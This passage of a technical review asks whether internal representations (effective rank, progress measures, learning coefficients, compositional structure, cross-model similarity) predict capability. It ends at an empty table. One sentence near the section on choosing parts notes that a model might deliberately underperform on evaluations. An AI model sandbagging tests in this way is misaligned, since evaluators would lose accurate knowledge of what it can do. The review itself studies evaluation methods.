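Li and colleagues also tracked effective rank through the three post-training stages of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1. Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and during preference optimization, in which it learns to favor the better of two answers. Effective rank fell steadily during reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check.

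They suspect that the rise during fine-tuning reflects memorization of the examples. To test this, they fine-tuned a series of OLMo-2 1B checkpoints on one set of conversations. Checkpoints from later in the initial run reached a lower loss on new conversations from the same set, but their loss on a different set stopped improving or got slightly worse. Effective rank was higher in the later checkpoints, although higher SciQ accuracy went with lower rank across the whole run.

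After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, Tülu solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. Rare successes are much more likely to show up in 256 attempts. For example, a model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has a 15 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts and a 92 percent chance in 256. Training seems to have made common solutions more common and some rare ones rarer, so it is unclear whether the fall in effective rank accompanied a gain or a loss in capability.

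### Grokking and progress measures

A much smaller and older experiment is a clearer case of internal structure forming before test scores rise. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small networks can memorize their training examples, fail on new ones for a long time and then quickly learn to get nearly all of them right. This is known as grokking. The 2025 paper *Beyond Progress Measures* traces the term "progress measure" to 2022 work by Barak and colleagues.

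*Beyond Progress Measures* describes a progress measure as a smoothly changing function of the activations that helps to predict a model's behavior. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found two such measures by working out exactly how a network did arithmetic.

The task was addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from 0 after 112, much as hours do on a clock. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The finished network adds *a* and *b* in four steps:

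1. It turns each number into a position on a circle. For *a*, the coordinates are cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number.
2. It adds the two angles, using the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and a similar one for the sine.
3. For every possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
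4. It does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

If the score used a single value of *k*, the best wrong answer would get 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. The best wrong answer gets only about 0.52 when the score is an equally weighted average over all five values.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed that their network uses its circles to calculate. Removing the five frequencies from its outputs reduced its performance to chance, while removing all other frequencies slightly improved it.

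These two operations define the progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its outputs contain only the five frequencies. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from its outputs.

| Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
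| 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The network first memorizes the training pairs, which does not require the five frequencies. It then relies increasingly on those frequencies, even for pairs it has memorized, so removing them hurts its performance more and more. Loss on new pairs stays high, presumably because the parts of the network that memorized the training pairs still interfere. Weight decay eventually removes those parts, and the network starts to answer new pairs correctly.

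For thousands of passes, the internal measures showed progress that test accuracy did not. But Nanda and colleagues could compute them only because they had already found the five frequencies in the finished network. Someone watching at pass 5,000 would not have known which frequencies to keep, and the researchers say they cannot predict when the jump will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the mechanism in a finished network, then look for that mechanism in earlier checkpoints.

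The review also describes work by Varma and colleagues (2023), who explained grokking as a competition between a memorizing solution and a general one. They predicted, and then confirmed, that a network that had learned the general solution could return to memorizing if trained further on too little data. Researchers can make such predictions when they understand both solutions, which they rarely do in a large language model.

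### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient can reveal changes in a network without a known mechanism. It describes how freely the weights can vary before the loss gets worse. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks,

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε^λ,

where *c* is a constant and λ is the coefficient. (Some cases need an extra logarithmic factor.) Take a network with two weights, *x* and *y*. If the loss rises as *x*² + *y*², the settings within ε of the minimum fill a disk with an area of πε, so λ is 1. If *y* has no effect and the loss rises as *x*², they fill a strip with a width of 2√ε, so λ is ½. A lower coefficient means that more changes to the weights are harmless, which suggests a simpler solution.

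In well-behaved statistical models, the coefficient is half the number of parameters. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports that in neural networks it also depends strongly on the training data. Researchers can't compute the volume directly for millions of weights, so they randomly sample weights near the current values, favoring those with low loss, and estimate the coefficient from the average rise in loss, as *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) explains.

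Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the coefficient in a two-layer language model with 3 million weights. Its plateaus divided training into five stages. The researchers then looked for other changes that coincided with them:

- By step 900, the model had learned which word piece tends to follow which.
- By step 6,500, it had learned common sequences of three and four pieces.
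- From step 6,500 to step 17,000, over two stages, it built an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word piece and predicts whatever followed it there.
- In the fifth stage, they found no significant change.

Attention heads are parts of a layer that move information between word pieces. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together during the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns changed measurably. An observer could in principle have used this as an early warning, but the researchers recognized it because they knew which heads belonged to the finished circuit.

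The coefficient indicates that something is changing, but not what, or whether the change is an improvement. It fell while the first half of the induction circuit was forming. It also fell over two stages in which a second network, which learned to fit linear functions to examples in its input, got worse at handling unusually large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to show up as separate stages, so the coefficient could easily miss a narrow skill.

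### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

A model can also have an ability that an evaluator's prompts fail to bring out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked them for small blue ones. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. The researchers then strengthened the model's internal components for particular concepts, such as "blue". This produced small blue circles in every run from about step 6,000, but not earlier, so the intervention was not simply supplying the ability.

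A similar experiment used photographs of celebrities. Ordinary prompts did not get the generator to produce women in hats even after 2 million training steps, but changing its internal representations did from around step 500,000, so a benchmark of ordinary prompts would have missed the ability.

In the experiment with circles, however, prompts that specified a stronger blue than usual worked from about the same training step as the internal intervention. An evaluator could therefore have got the same information from better prompts, without access to the model's internals. Both methods also required knowing which ability to look for.

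In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of forecasting ability in the language model Qwen3-0.6B before training it on any numerical series. They fitted a linear map from the activation at each token to a single number, which turned a passage of Wikipedia text into a curve. When they matched 1,920 such curves to the closest real time series, the matches included 686 different series. With random weights instead of trained ones, the matches included only 54.

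To forecast a series, Roger and colleagues found the curve that best matched its first half and used the rest of that curve as the prediction. The average squared error was 16 percent lower than from repeating the last known value, but the method was more accurate in only 37 percent of cases. This is thin evidence of forecasting ability, since much of the accuracy comes from searching through 10,000 curves. Their stronger evidence is that, with further training, the pretrained model reached a given level of accuracy in about a seventh of the steps the same network needed when it started from random weights. But for that result they measured the model's forecasts, not its geometry.

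### Comparing one run with another

An internal sign is useful to an outside evaluator only if it means the same thing in different runs. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) found one that does, though it answers only the very easy question of whether a model has been trained. For each document, they measured how far the activations lie from those of other documents and how many directions the activations vary in. As the text passed through the layers, all eight trained models, from five families, moved into the same small region of a chart of these two quantities and stayed there. Most of the 156 networks with random weights drifted away from it.

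The measure distinguishes trained from untrained networks without using their outputs. But it can hardly rank trained models, because they typically fall within about 20 percent of their group's center. In Pythia-1.4B, almost none of the readings from the deeper layers fell in the region at training step 256, but most did by step 512.

It is unclear whether this jump comes before a change in behavior. Pythia models process about 2 million word pieces per step, so the jump happened after roughly 0.5 to 1.1 billion word pieces. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that Pythia-1B's accuracy on a grammar test rose from about 50 percent to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion word pieces. In OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly leveled off after 33 billion, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. Those later changes could reflect abilities the grammar test does not cover, or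 they could have no effect on ability.

Matched runs provide better evidence that geometry can provide information that loss does not. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four versions of a 254-million-weight model on the same 100 billion word pieces, after first training three of them on symbolic data. The table shows each version's final perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) and average accuracy on 17 language tasks.

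| Initial symbolic training | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| Algorithms such as sorting | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Nested brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Formal logic | 11.074 | 87.4% |

All four versions went through an expansion and then a compression, as in the study by Li and colleagues, and the logic version had the lowest effective rank during the compression. The logic version had the same perplexity as the brackets version but was 7 points more accurate, so here effective rank reflected a difference in accuracy that loss did not.

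The link could be a coincidence, since there was only one full run of each kind. It also may not hold for other changes to training, because effective rank added almost nothing to predictions of loss in the experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues. A developer could use effective rank to compare versions of one model, after checking that it tracks ability for the kind of change in question. Forecasting is harder, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists predicting which capabilities will appear during training as an unsolved problem.

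## Compositional structure in representations

Dimensionality measures how many directions a model's activations use, but not what those directions represent. Researchers who study compositional structure examine whether a model represents new combinations with the same parts it uses for familiar ones.

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) gives the example of a person who knows the meanings of "to run" and "slowly" and so understands "to run slowly" on first hearing it. The ability matters to evaluators because no test can cover all the combinations. If images vary in six attributes with ten possible values each, there are a million kinds of image. A model that memorized them would need a million representations, but a model that had one vector for each attribute value and added them together would need only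 60 vectors. Signs of reusable parts in a model's representations would therefore suggest that it can also handle combinations missing from the test.

### Measuring composition with four pictures

Suppose that two image models, A and B, each compute two numbers for a picture of a colored shape.

| Picture | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Blue circle | (5, 1) | (5, 1) |
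| Red square | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Blue square | (5, 4) | (−2, 8) |

Parallelism measures whether the same change to the input always moves the activation in the same direction. In model A, changing red to blue adds (4, 0) to the activation for both circles and squares, so the cosine of the angle between the two difference vectors is 1. In model B, the change adds (4, 0) for circles but (−3, 4) for squares, so the cosine is −0.6.

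Transfer measures whether a classifier trained on some combinations works on the others. If we train a color classifier on every picture except the blue square, it puts the boundary halfway between red and blue, where the first number is 3. It labels the blue square blue in model A but red in model B. A shape classifier trained on the same three pictures puts its boundary where the second number is 2.5 and works in both models.

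Reconstruction error measures how closely a sum of parts can reproduce the whole. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) defines a general version called tree reconstruction error. The evaluator chooses a rule for combining parts and a measure of distance, then searches for the part vectors that bring the rebuilt representations as close as possible to the real ones. The average distance that remains is the error. With addition as the rule, the parts red = (1, 0), blue = (5, 0), circle = (0, 1) and square = (0, 4) rebuild model A exactly. For model B, the best parts leave an average error of 2.02 units.

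Researchers often report the share of variance that the rebuilt points explain (R²), which is 1 for model A and 0.72 for model B. The parts have so much freedom to fit the points that even four points placed at random would average about 0.67, so model B's score is only slightly better than chance. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) corrects for this by dividing the reconstruction error by the error obtained with randomly assigned attributes.

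Model B also shows why being able to read an attribute with a probe isn't enough. A color classifier trained on all four pictures works perfectly in model B, because the two numbers add up to 6 for both blue pictures and to 5 or less for both red ones. But a classifier trained without the blue square fails to identify its color, even though the activations contain that information.

### Composition without skill

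Low reconstruction error can coexist with poor performance. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to communicate. In each pair, the speaker saw two objects, such as a red circle and a blue triangle, and sent a short string of characters. The listener had to work out the objects' attributes from the string. Andreas kept a third of the possible combinations out of training.

Pairs whose messages had a lower reconstruction error lost less of their reward on new combinations (a correlation of 0.50 between the error and the loss), but they also tended to earn less reward overall (a correlation of 0.57 between the error and the reward). This is largely because some speakers sent the same message whatever they saw. Such a language is easy to rebuild from parts and does no worse on new objects than on old ones, but it communicates nothing. These languages may not be the whole explanation, since both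 correlations remained among the pairs that earned more than half the possible reward on new objects.

Low error was not necessary for good generalization either. Two of the languages had errors of 4.30 and 2.96, yet they earned nearly the same reward on new combinations, 0.61 and 0.59.

### Recovering the parts of a task

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found a much closer link in networks trained on artificial tasks. In each task, the network received a description of the task and had to imitate a small network. The researchers built this small network by adding up a few weight matrices from a fixed set, for example 3 out of 16, each with its own strength. They tested the trained network on combinations of matrices that it had not seen in training.

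A linear decoder was trained to recover the matrices and their strengths from the network's activations. The decoder's success explained at least 94 percent of the variance in performance on new tasks when the share of tasks kept out of training varied, and between 84 and 93 percent when network size varied under six ways of describing the task.

One kind of description listed the matrices and their strengths, so the input already contained the parts. In networks that failed to generalize, the deeper layers had lost this information. Another kind contained only worked examples. A linear decoder could not recover the parts from that input (R² = −0.23), but it could recover them from the activations (0.90) of a network that also did well on new tasks (0.97). Successful networks therefore seem to extract the parts and keep them in a form that a linear decoder can read.

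Redhardt and colleagues also found that larger networks and more training tasks improved generalization, so an evaluator could have predicted some of these differences from size and data alone. The experiments do not show how much the decoder would improve that prediction.

Their test on four image generators is closer to a practical evaluation. They wrote 27 families of prompts that combine several concepts, such as a panda with melons for eyes and a Hawaiian shirt. They used a separate model to judge whether each picture was right, and a linear decoder to try to recover the concepts from the generator's activations. Across the prompt families, the decoder's success explained 49 percent of the variance in the generator's success rate for FLUX.1-dev and 76 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Compared with predicting the average success rate for every family, using the decoder's success would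 therefore reduce the typical error by 29 percent for FLUX.1-dev and 51 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

This is useful because it concerns which requests a model will fail on, not only how good the model is overall. But the same prompts tended to be hard for all four generators, so one generator's success rates might predict another's as well as activations do.

### Additive structure in image models

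The way a model is trained can produce both compositional structure and good generalization. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers from scratch to recognize two attributes, such as shape and color, and varied the share of combinations that appeared in training. In the table, "balanced" probes are trained on every combination.

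| Combinations seen in training | Accuracy of balanced probe | Additive structure | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Below 80% | Little | Near chance |
| 25% to 75% | About 100% | Starting to appear | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | About 100% | R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle range, the classifiers resembled model B, since a probe could read both attributes but the representations were not yet a neat sum of their parts. Even with four times as many training images of the same combinations, the classifiers' accuracy still fell by 60 to 80 percent on new combinations.

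Anyone who knew which combinations these classifiers were trained on could predict both their structure and their accuracy. The structure would be more informative for a released model whose training data are secret. Uselis and colleagues also prove that if a representation is perfectly additive and its part vectors are sufficiently independent, training on two combinations per attribute value is enough to learn a classifier that works on all the other combinations.

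A later paper by the same researchers, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), starts instead from a model that generalizes and proves what structure it must have. The proof covers attributes with two values and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent. In the four-picture example, suppose that classifiers trained on any three pictures always label the fourth correctly, and that they assign the same probabilities whichever three are used. The representation must then be a sum of parts, and the direction for color must be perpendicular to the direction for shape, as in model A.

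Real models satisfy these conditions only partly. In image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, sums of parts explained about 40 to 60 percent of the variance, compared with 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline. Changes in the same attribute had somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.54, and changes in different attributes were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. In a network with random weights, the cosine for different attributes was 0.32.

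Uselis and colleagues then trained probes on 10 percent of the combinations and tested them on others. On all three image collections, models with a more additive structure had higher accuracy. This is limited evidence because both measures of composition come from the same activations. Stronger evidence is that the trend also appeared when models labeled pictures in their usual way, by matching them with text descriptions. The network with random weights did badly on both structure and accuracy, so the architecture alone is unlikely to explain the trend. Better-trained models could still do better on both for other reasons.

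### Language models and tree-like geometry

The evidence for language models is more indirect. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) generated 17-word sentences from lists of words. The freest version had 12 independent choices per sentence. In other versions, they tied neighboring words together, leaving as few as 3. In every model they tested, sentences with more independent choices had activations with a higher intrinsic dimension.

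After about 1,000 training steps, shuffling the words in a sentence began to make the intrinsic dimension of the Pythia models' representations collapse. Scores on language tasks began to rise at about the same time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the dimension had started to reflect meaning. However, shuffling also increases the number of different final words, which may explain some of the collapse, since Osman and colleagues showed that this alone can change the estimate.

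Intrinsic dimension describes the sentences better than it ranks the models. The difference in dimension between the freest and the most restricted sentences settled at about 25 in Pythia models of different sizes, and wider models did not have a higher intrinsic dimension. An evaluator could perhaps use this pattern to tell a barely trained model from a trained one, but not to tell which of two trained models is more capable.

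Language also has nested parts, such as phrases within clauses, which a tree describes more naturally than a sum. To test whether four points fit a tree, we can split them into two pairs in each of the three possible ways. For each split, we add the distances within the two pairs. If the points fit a tree perfectly, the two largest sums are equal. If not, we measure the departure from a tree by taking half the difference between those two sums and dividing it by the largest distance between any two points. Model A's points form a rectangle with sides of 4 and 3 and diagonals of 5, so the sums are 6, 8 and 10 and the measure is 0.2. A perfectly additive representation is therefore not a tree, and a model could have either structure without the other.

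Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, applied this measure to ten open-weight models and found no consistent relation with model size. As size increased from 1.5 billion to 7 billion weights, the final layer became slightly more tree-like in Qwen's general models (a change of −0.029) and slightly less so in its mathematics models (+0.035).

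Specialization had larger effects, but not always in the expected direction. On programming problems, Qwen's 7-billion-weight coding model was more tree-like than the general model (0.438 against 0.676, where lower means more tree-like). On mathematics problems, the mathematics model was less tree-like than the general one (0.600 against 0.549). Yang and colleagues say that a low value for one model is weak evidence of how well it performs.

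The absolute values are also hard to interpret. Under the published formula, no four points can score above 0.5, and with straight-line distances the limit is about 0.29, the value for a square. Yet the reported medians are close to 1 in the middle layers, so the actual calculation must differ from the published formula.

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) also found an uneven relation between model size and the number of linear directions. From the Llama model with 8 billion weights to the one with 70 billion, the count fell from 501 to 274 for legal reasoning but stayed at 501 for mathematics. A comparison of only two models is weak evidence of a general trend.

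### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Some researchers doubt that good performance implies good internal structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) argues against the belief that representations improve as models scale, and proposes that ordinary training tends to produce fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the model stores a single concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if behaviors that should be independent affect one another.

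Kumar and colleagues take their main evidence from tiny networks that each draw a single picture. Visitors to Picbreeder, a website for breeding images, had evolved some of these networks by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked. The researchers trained others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The outputs matched, but the evolved networks had much more orderly internal parts.

Two programs that add whole numbers below 100 can both solve all 10,000 problems correctly and still differ in how easily they can be changed. One might have a single procedure for carrying digits, and the other might have ten copies of it, one for each possible last digit of the first number. No test on those problems can tell the programs apart, but switching to base 8 would require changing one procedure in the first and ten in the second. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the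 general problem that two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still respond differently to an intervention.

This is a good argument for looking inside models, especially if capability includes what a model can do after further training. But an evaluator could also find such differences by training both models on a new task and comparing how quickly they learn.

The picture experiment also does not show that large language models have fractured representations, or that fracture limits their abilities. A network that draws only one picture gains nothing from reusing its parts elsewhere. Language models learn from a wide variety of text, and the experiments on image classifiers suggest that variety encourages shared structure, at least when training covers most combinations.

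Howe and Wingate (2026) show in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* that language models can treat different forms of the same concept separately, such as a fact stated in English and in Swahili or a function written in Python and in Haskell. This resembles fracture but does not directly test the hypothesis. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports that changing one feature inside a model often affects many concepts, even when the features barely interact. Perpendicular directions are therefore not enough to show that a model can use its parts independently.

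### Choosing the right parts

All of these measures of composition depend on the evaluator's choice of parts. In the four-picture example, we could describe each picture by its color and by whether it belongs to the group "red circle or blue square". These two attributes identify every picture, just as color and shape do. But if we try to rebuild the same activations from model A with them, R² falls from 1 to 0.64, slightly worse than the average for random points.

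Grammar offers a reasonable way to divide phrases into parts. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) splits each phrase according to its syntax tree to measure reconstruction error in language models. Even then, a phrase's meaning is not always the sum of its parts. When Andreas measured two-word phrases, "lip service" and "nest egg" were among the hardest to reconstruct from their words, as they should be. A model that represented them additively would score better on composition but represent their meanings less accurately.

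Addition also ignores relations between parts. "A cat on a person" and "a person on a cat" have the same parts, so they would have the same sum. Andreas handled order in the communication game by applying a different transformation to each position before adding. But more flexible rules fit more easily, and if the rules are unrestricted, some rule will rebuild any representation perfectly as long as each input has its own description.

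The choice is much harder for the skills that evaluators worry about. Redhardt and colleagues note that the process behind real-world data is mostly unknown. Nobody has an agreed list of the parts of, say, breaking into a computer network. An evaluator with such a list could also test the model on problems that combine the parts in new ways, which would measure the skill more directly unless the model was deliberately underperforming.

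## Similarity between the representations of different models

An evaluator who looks for compositional structure must first decide what the parts of a task are. Comparing the representations of two models avoids this step. The evaluator gives both models the same inputs and checks whether inputs close together in one model are also close together in the other. If capable models all arrive at similar representations, a model whose representations closely resemble those of a strong reference model is probably capable too.

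### Three ways to compare representations

Comparing activations number by number makes little sense, since one model may compute 768 numbers for each input and another 4,096. Researchers therefore compare the relations between inputs. Suppose, to keep things small, that two models each compute a single number per word:

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 2 |
| car | 6 | 10 |
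| bus | 8 | 7 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two models by the distances between inputs in each model's representations. The researcher ranks the distances between all pairs of inputs within each model, then correlates the two rankings.

| Pair | Distance in A (rank) | Distance in B (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 1 (1) | 2 (1) |
| cat, car | 6 (4) | 10 (6) |
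| cat, bus | 8 (6) | 7 (4) |
| dog, car | 5 (3) | 8 (5) |
| dog, bus | 7 (5) | 5 (3) |
| car, bus | 2 (2) | 3 (2) |

The correlation between the ranks is 0.54. The animals are separate from the vehicles in both models, but the car is farther from the animals in one model and the bus is farther in the other.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses products instead of distances. In its linear version, the researcher subtracts each model's average activation and then takes the dot product of every two inputs' activations. For "cat" and "bus" in model A, this is −3.75 × 4.25, or about −15.9. If *K* and *L* are the two models' tables of products, then

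CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²).

The result is 1 if the two tables are proportional. For these models it is 0.78, which is higher than the RSA correlation because the largest products count most, and these mainly reflect the contrast between animals and vehicles.

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap ignores how large the distances are. For each input, the researcher lists its *k* nearest neighbors in each model, calculates the share of neighbors that appear in both lists, and averages over all inputs. With *k* = 1, the overlap is 1, because in both models the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbors, and so are the car and the bus. With *k* = 2, it is 0.75, because the second-nearest neighbor of both the cat and the dog is the car in model A and the bus in model B.

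### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are shadows of the same world. They argued that each additional task or piece of data rules out some representations, so fewer are available to a model that handles many tasks well. Larger models can also compute a wider range of functions, which makes them more likely to find one of the representations that remain.

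Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision models by how many of 19 visual tasks they could solve. The representations of the models that solved most of the tasks resembled one another more than those of the weak models did.

They then compared language models with vision models such as DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They gave each of 1,024 Wikipedia images to the vision model and its caption to the language model, then calculated the mutual nearest-neighbor overlap with *k* = 10. The overlap was below 0.3 for every language model they compared with DINOv2, but it rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text.

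Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, also rose linearly with the overlap. Scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, stayed low over much of the overlap's range and then rose abruptly. An evaluator could have used the overlap to estimate HellaSwag accuracy, but the models' error at predicting text might have worked at least as well, because the overlap closely followed that error.

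### Newer models depart from the trend

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 55 language models, 19 from the original study and 36 newer ones. For each benchmark, they fitted a straight line relating the original models' scores to their overlap with DINOv2, then used it to predict the newer models' overlap from their scores. The table shows the share of variance explained (R²), averaged over four sizes of DINOv2.

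| Benchmark | Original models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logical reasoning) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | 0.34 | −1.75 |

A negative value means the line did worse than predicting the newer models' average overlap for each of them. For GSM8K, the line's squared errors were 2.75 times as large. The newer models scored higher than the older ones, but their overlap had mostly stopped rising.

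This is a severe test, because the newer models' average is hard to beat if they all have a similar overlap. But an evaluator would face the same difficulty, since a measure that barely differs between strong models can't be used to rank them. Instruction tuning and other later training don't explain the result, because the line also failed for newer models that had only the initial training on text. When Koepke and colleagues measured similarity with RSA and CKA instead, the line failed on all six benchmarks.

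They also question what the overlap measures. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbor of a car may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbor may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model, so the two no longer match. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, the overlap with *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap between two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes stayed at about 0.6, even for the single nearest neighbor, as the collection grew to a million.

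The overlap between vision and language did stay stable when the neighborhood was always the nearest 1 percent of the collection. Among a million images, the relation between this overlap and language ability disappeared for the ten nearest neighbors but returned for the nearest 1 percent. The original study used ten neighbors out of 1,024, which is also about 1 percent, so it probably measured agreement about broad categories.

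Another experiment supports this interpretation. Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B on ImageNet photographs with captions of about 500 words. The RSA correlation was 0.75 when they kept only the three directions with the most variance in each model's representations, and 0.55 when they kept all directions. If capable models agree mainly about broad categories, the similarity between their representations could stop increasing once a model has learned those categories, even if its reasoning keeps improving.

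The overlap also depends on how the researcher pairs images with captions. As Koepke and colleagues increased the number of generated images per caption to 12, the overlap fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while RSA and CKA hardly changed. Overlaps from different collections are therefore not comparable.

### Correcting for width and depth

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, find that a model's width and depth can also raise raw similarity, regardless of what the model has learned.

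Wide models can appear similar by chance. Two unrelated sets of random activations, each with *d* numbers for each of *n* inputs, have a linear CKA of about *d*/(*n* + *d*) instead of 0. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.8 for a width of 4,096. The effect is smaller in real models, whose variance lies in fewer directions, but a wider model can still seem closer to the reference just because it is wider. Since capable models tend to be wide, this can create a correlation between similarity and capability.

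Nearest-neighbor overlap largely avoids this problem. If two models are unrelated, their expected overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1), whatever their width, because each of an input's *n* − 1 possible neighbors has that chance of being in the second model's list. For *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024, this is about 0.01. In the four-word example, where *k* = 2, it is 0.67, so the overlap of 0.75 was hardly better than chance.

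Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest similarity, so deeper models have more chances of a high accidental value. Among 100 independent comparisons of unrelated data, the highest value is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and among 1,000 it is about 3.2. Neighboring layers resemble each other, which makes the effect smaller but does not remove it.

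Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling:

1. Pair the images with captions at random, using the same random pairing for all layers.
2. Recompute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest value.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times and find the threshold τ that only about 5 percent of the values exceed.
4. Replace the real similarity *s* with (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or with 0 if *s* is below τ.

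A raw CKA of 0.6 falls to 0.2 when the threshold is 0.5, but a raw overlap of 0.16 only falls to 0.14 when the threshold is 0.02.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear CKA with the vision models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' capability ranking before the correction and 0.45 after it. For nearest-neighbor overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the distances between them.

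The figure of 0.85 is less useful to an evaluator than it looks because it comes from 12 language models in the older BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and the trend does not hold for newer models even with chance similarity removed. Koepke and colleagues also object to calling this agreement local, because it is again measured over the nearest 1 percent of a small collection.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models' agreement about which inputs belong together extends beyond neighborhoods. The researchers connected all the inputs in each model with a minimum spanning tree, as IdEst does, and counted the links that two models' trees share. After the shuffling correction, larger models shared more links, and across the 204 pairs of models this measure had a rank correlation of 0.97 with nearest-neighbor overlap. But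 a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so the high correlation is weak evidence of agreement on a larger scale.

Different models' representations seem to match much more in which inputs are close together than in how close they are. You et al. gave a shared link less weight when its length differed between the two models. When a 10 percent difference cut a link's weight to about 0.39, the corrected similarity fell to 39 percent of its original value for neighborhoods and 35 percent for trees. Similarity also rose less steeply with model size as they made the requirement stricter.

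### A test with detailed captions

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether caption quality explains why the trend seemed to stop. They compared 21 language models from the BLOOMZ, Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. For each language model, they calculated the nearest-neighbor overlap with *k* = 10 on 1,024 images, using the best-matching pair of layers. They repeated this for five random samples of images, except on the Wikipedia set, which has only 1,024 images.

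The table shows how the overlap correlated with benchmark accuracy. The confidence intervals treat the 21 models as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

| Captions | Benchmark | Correlation | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
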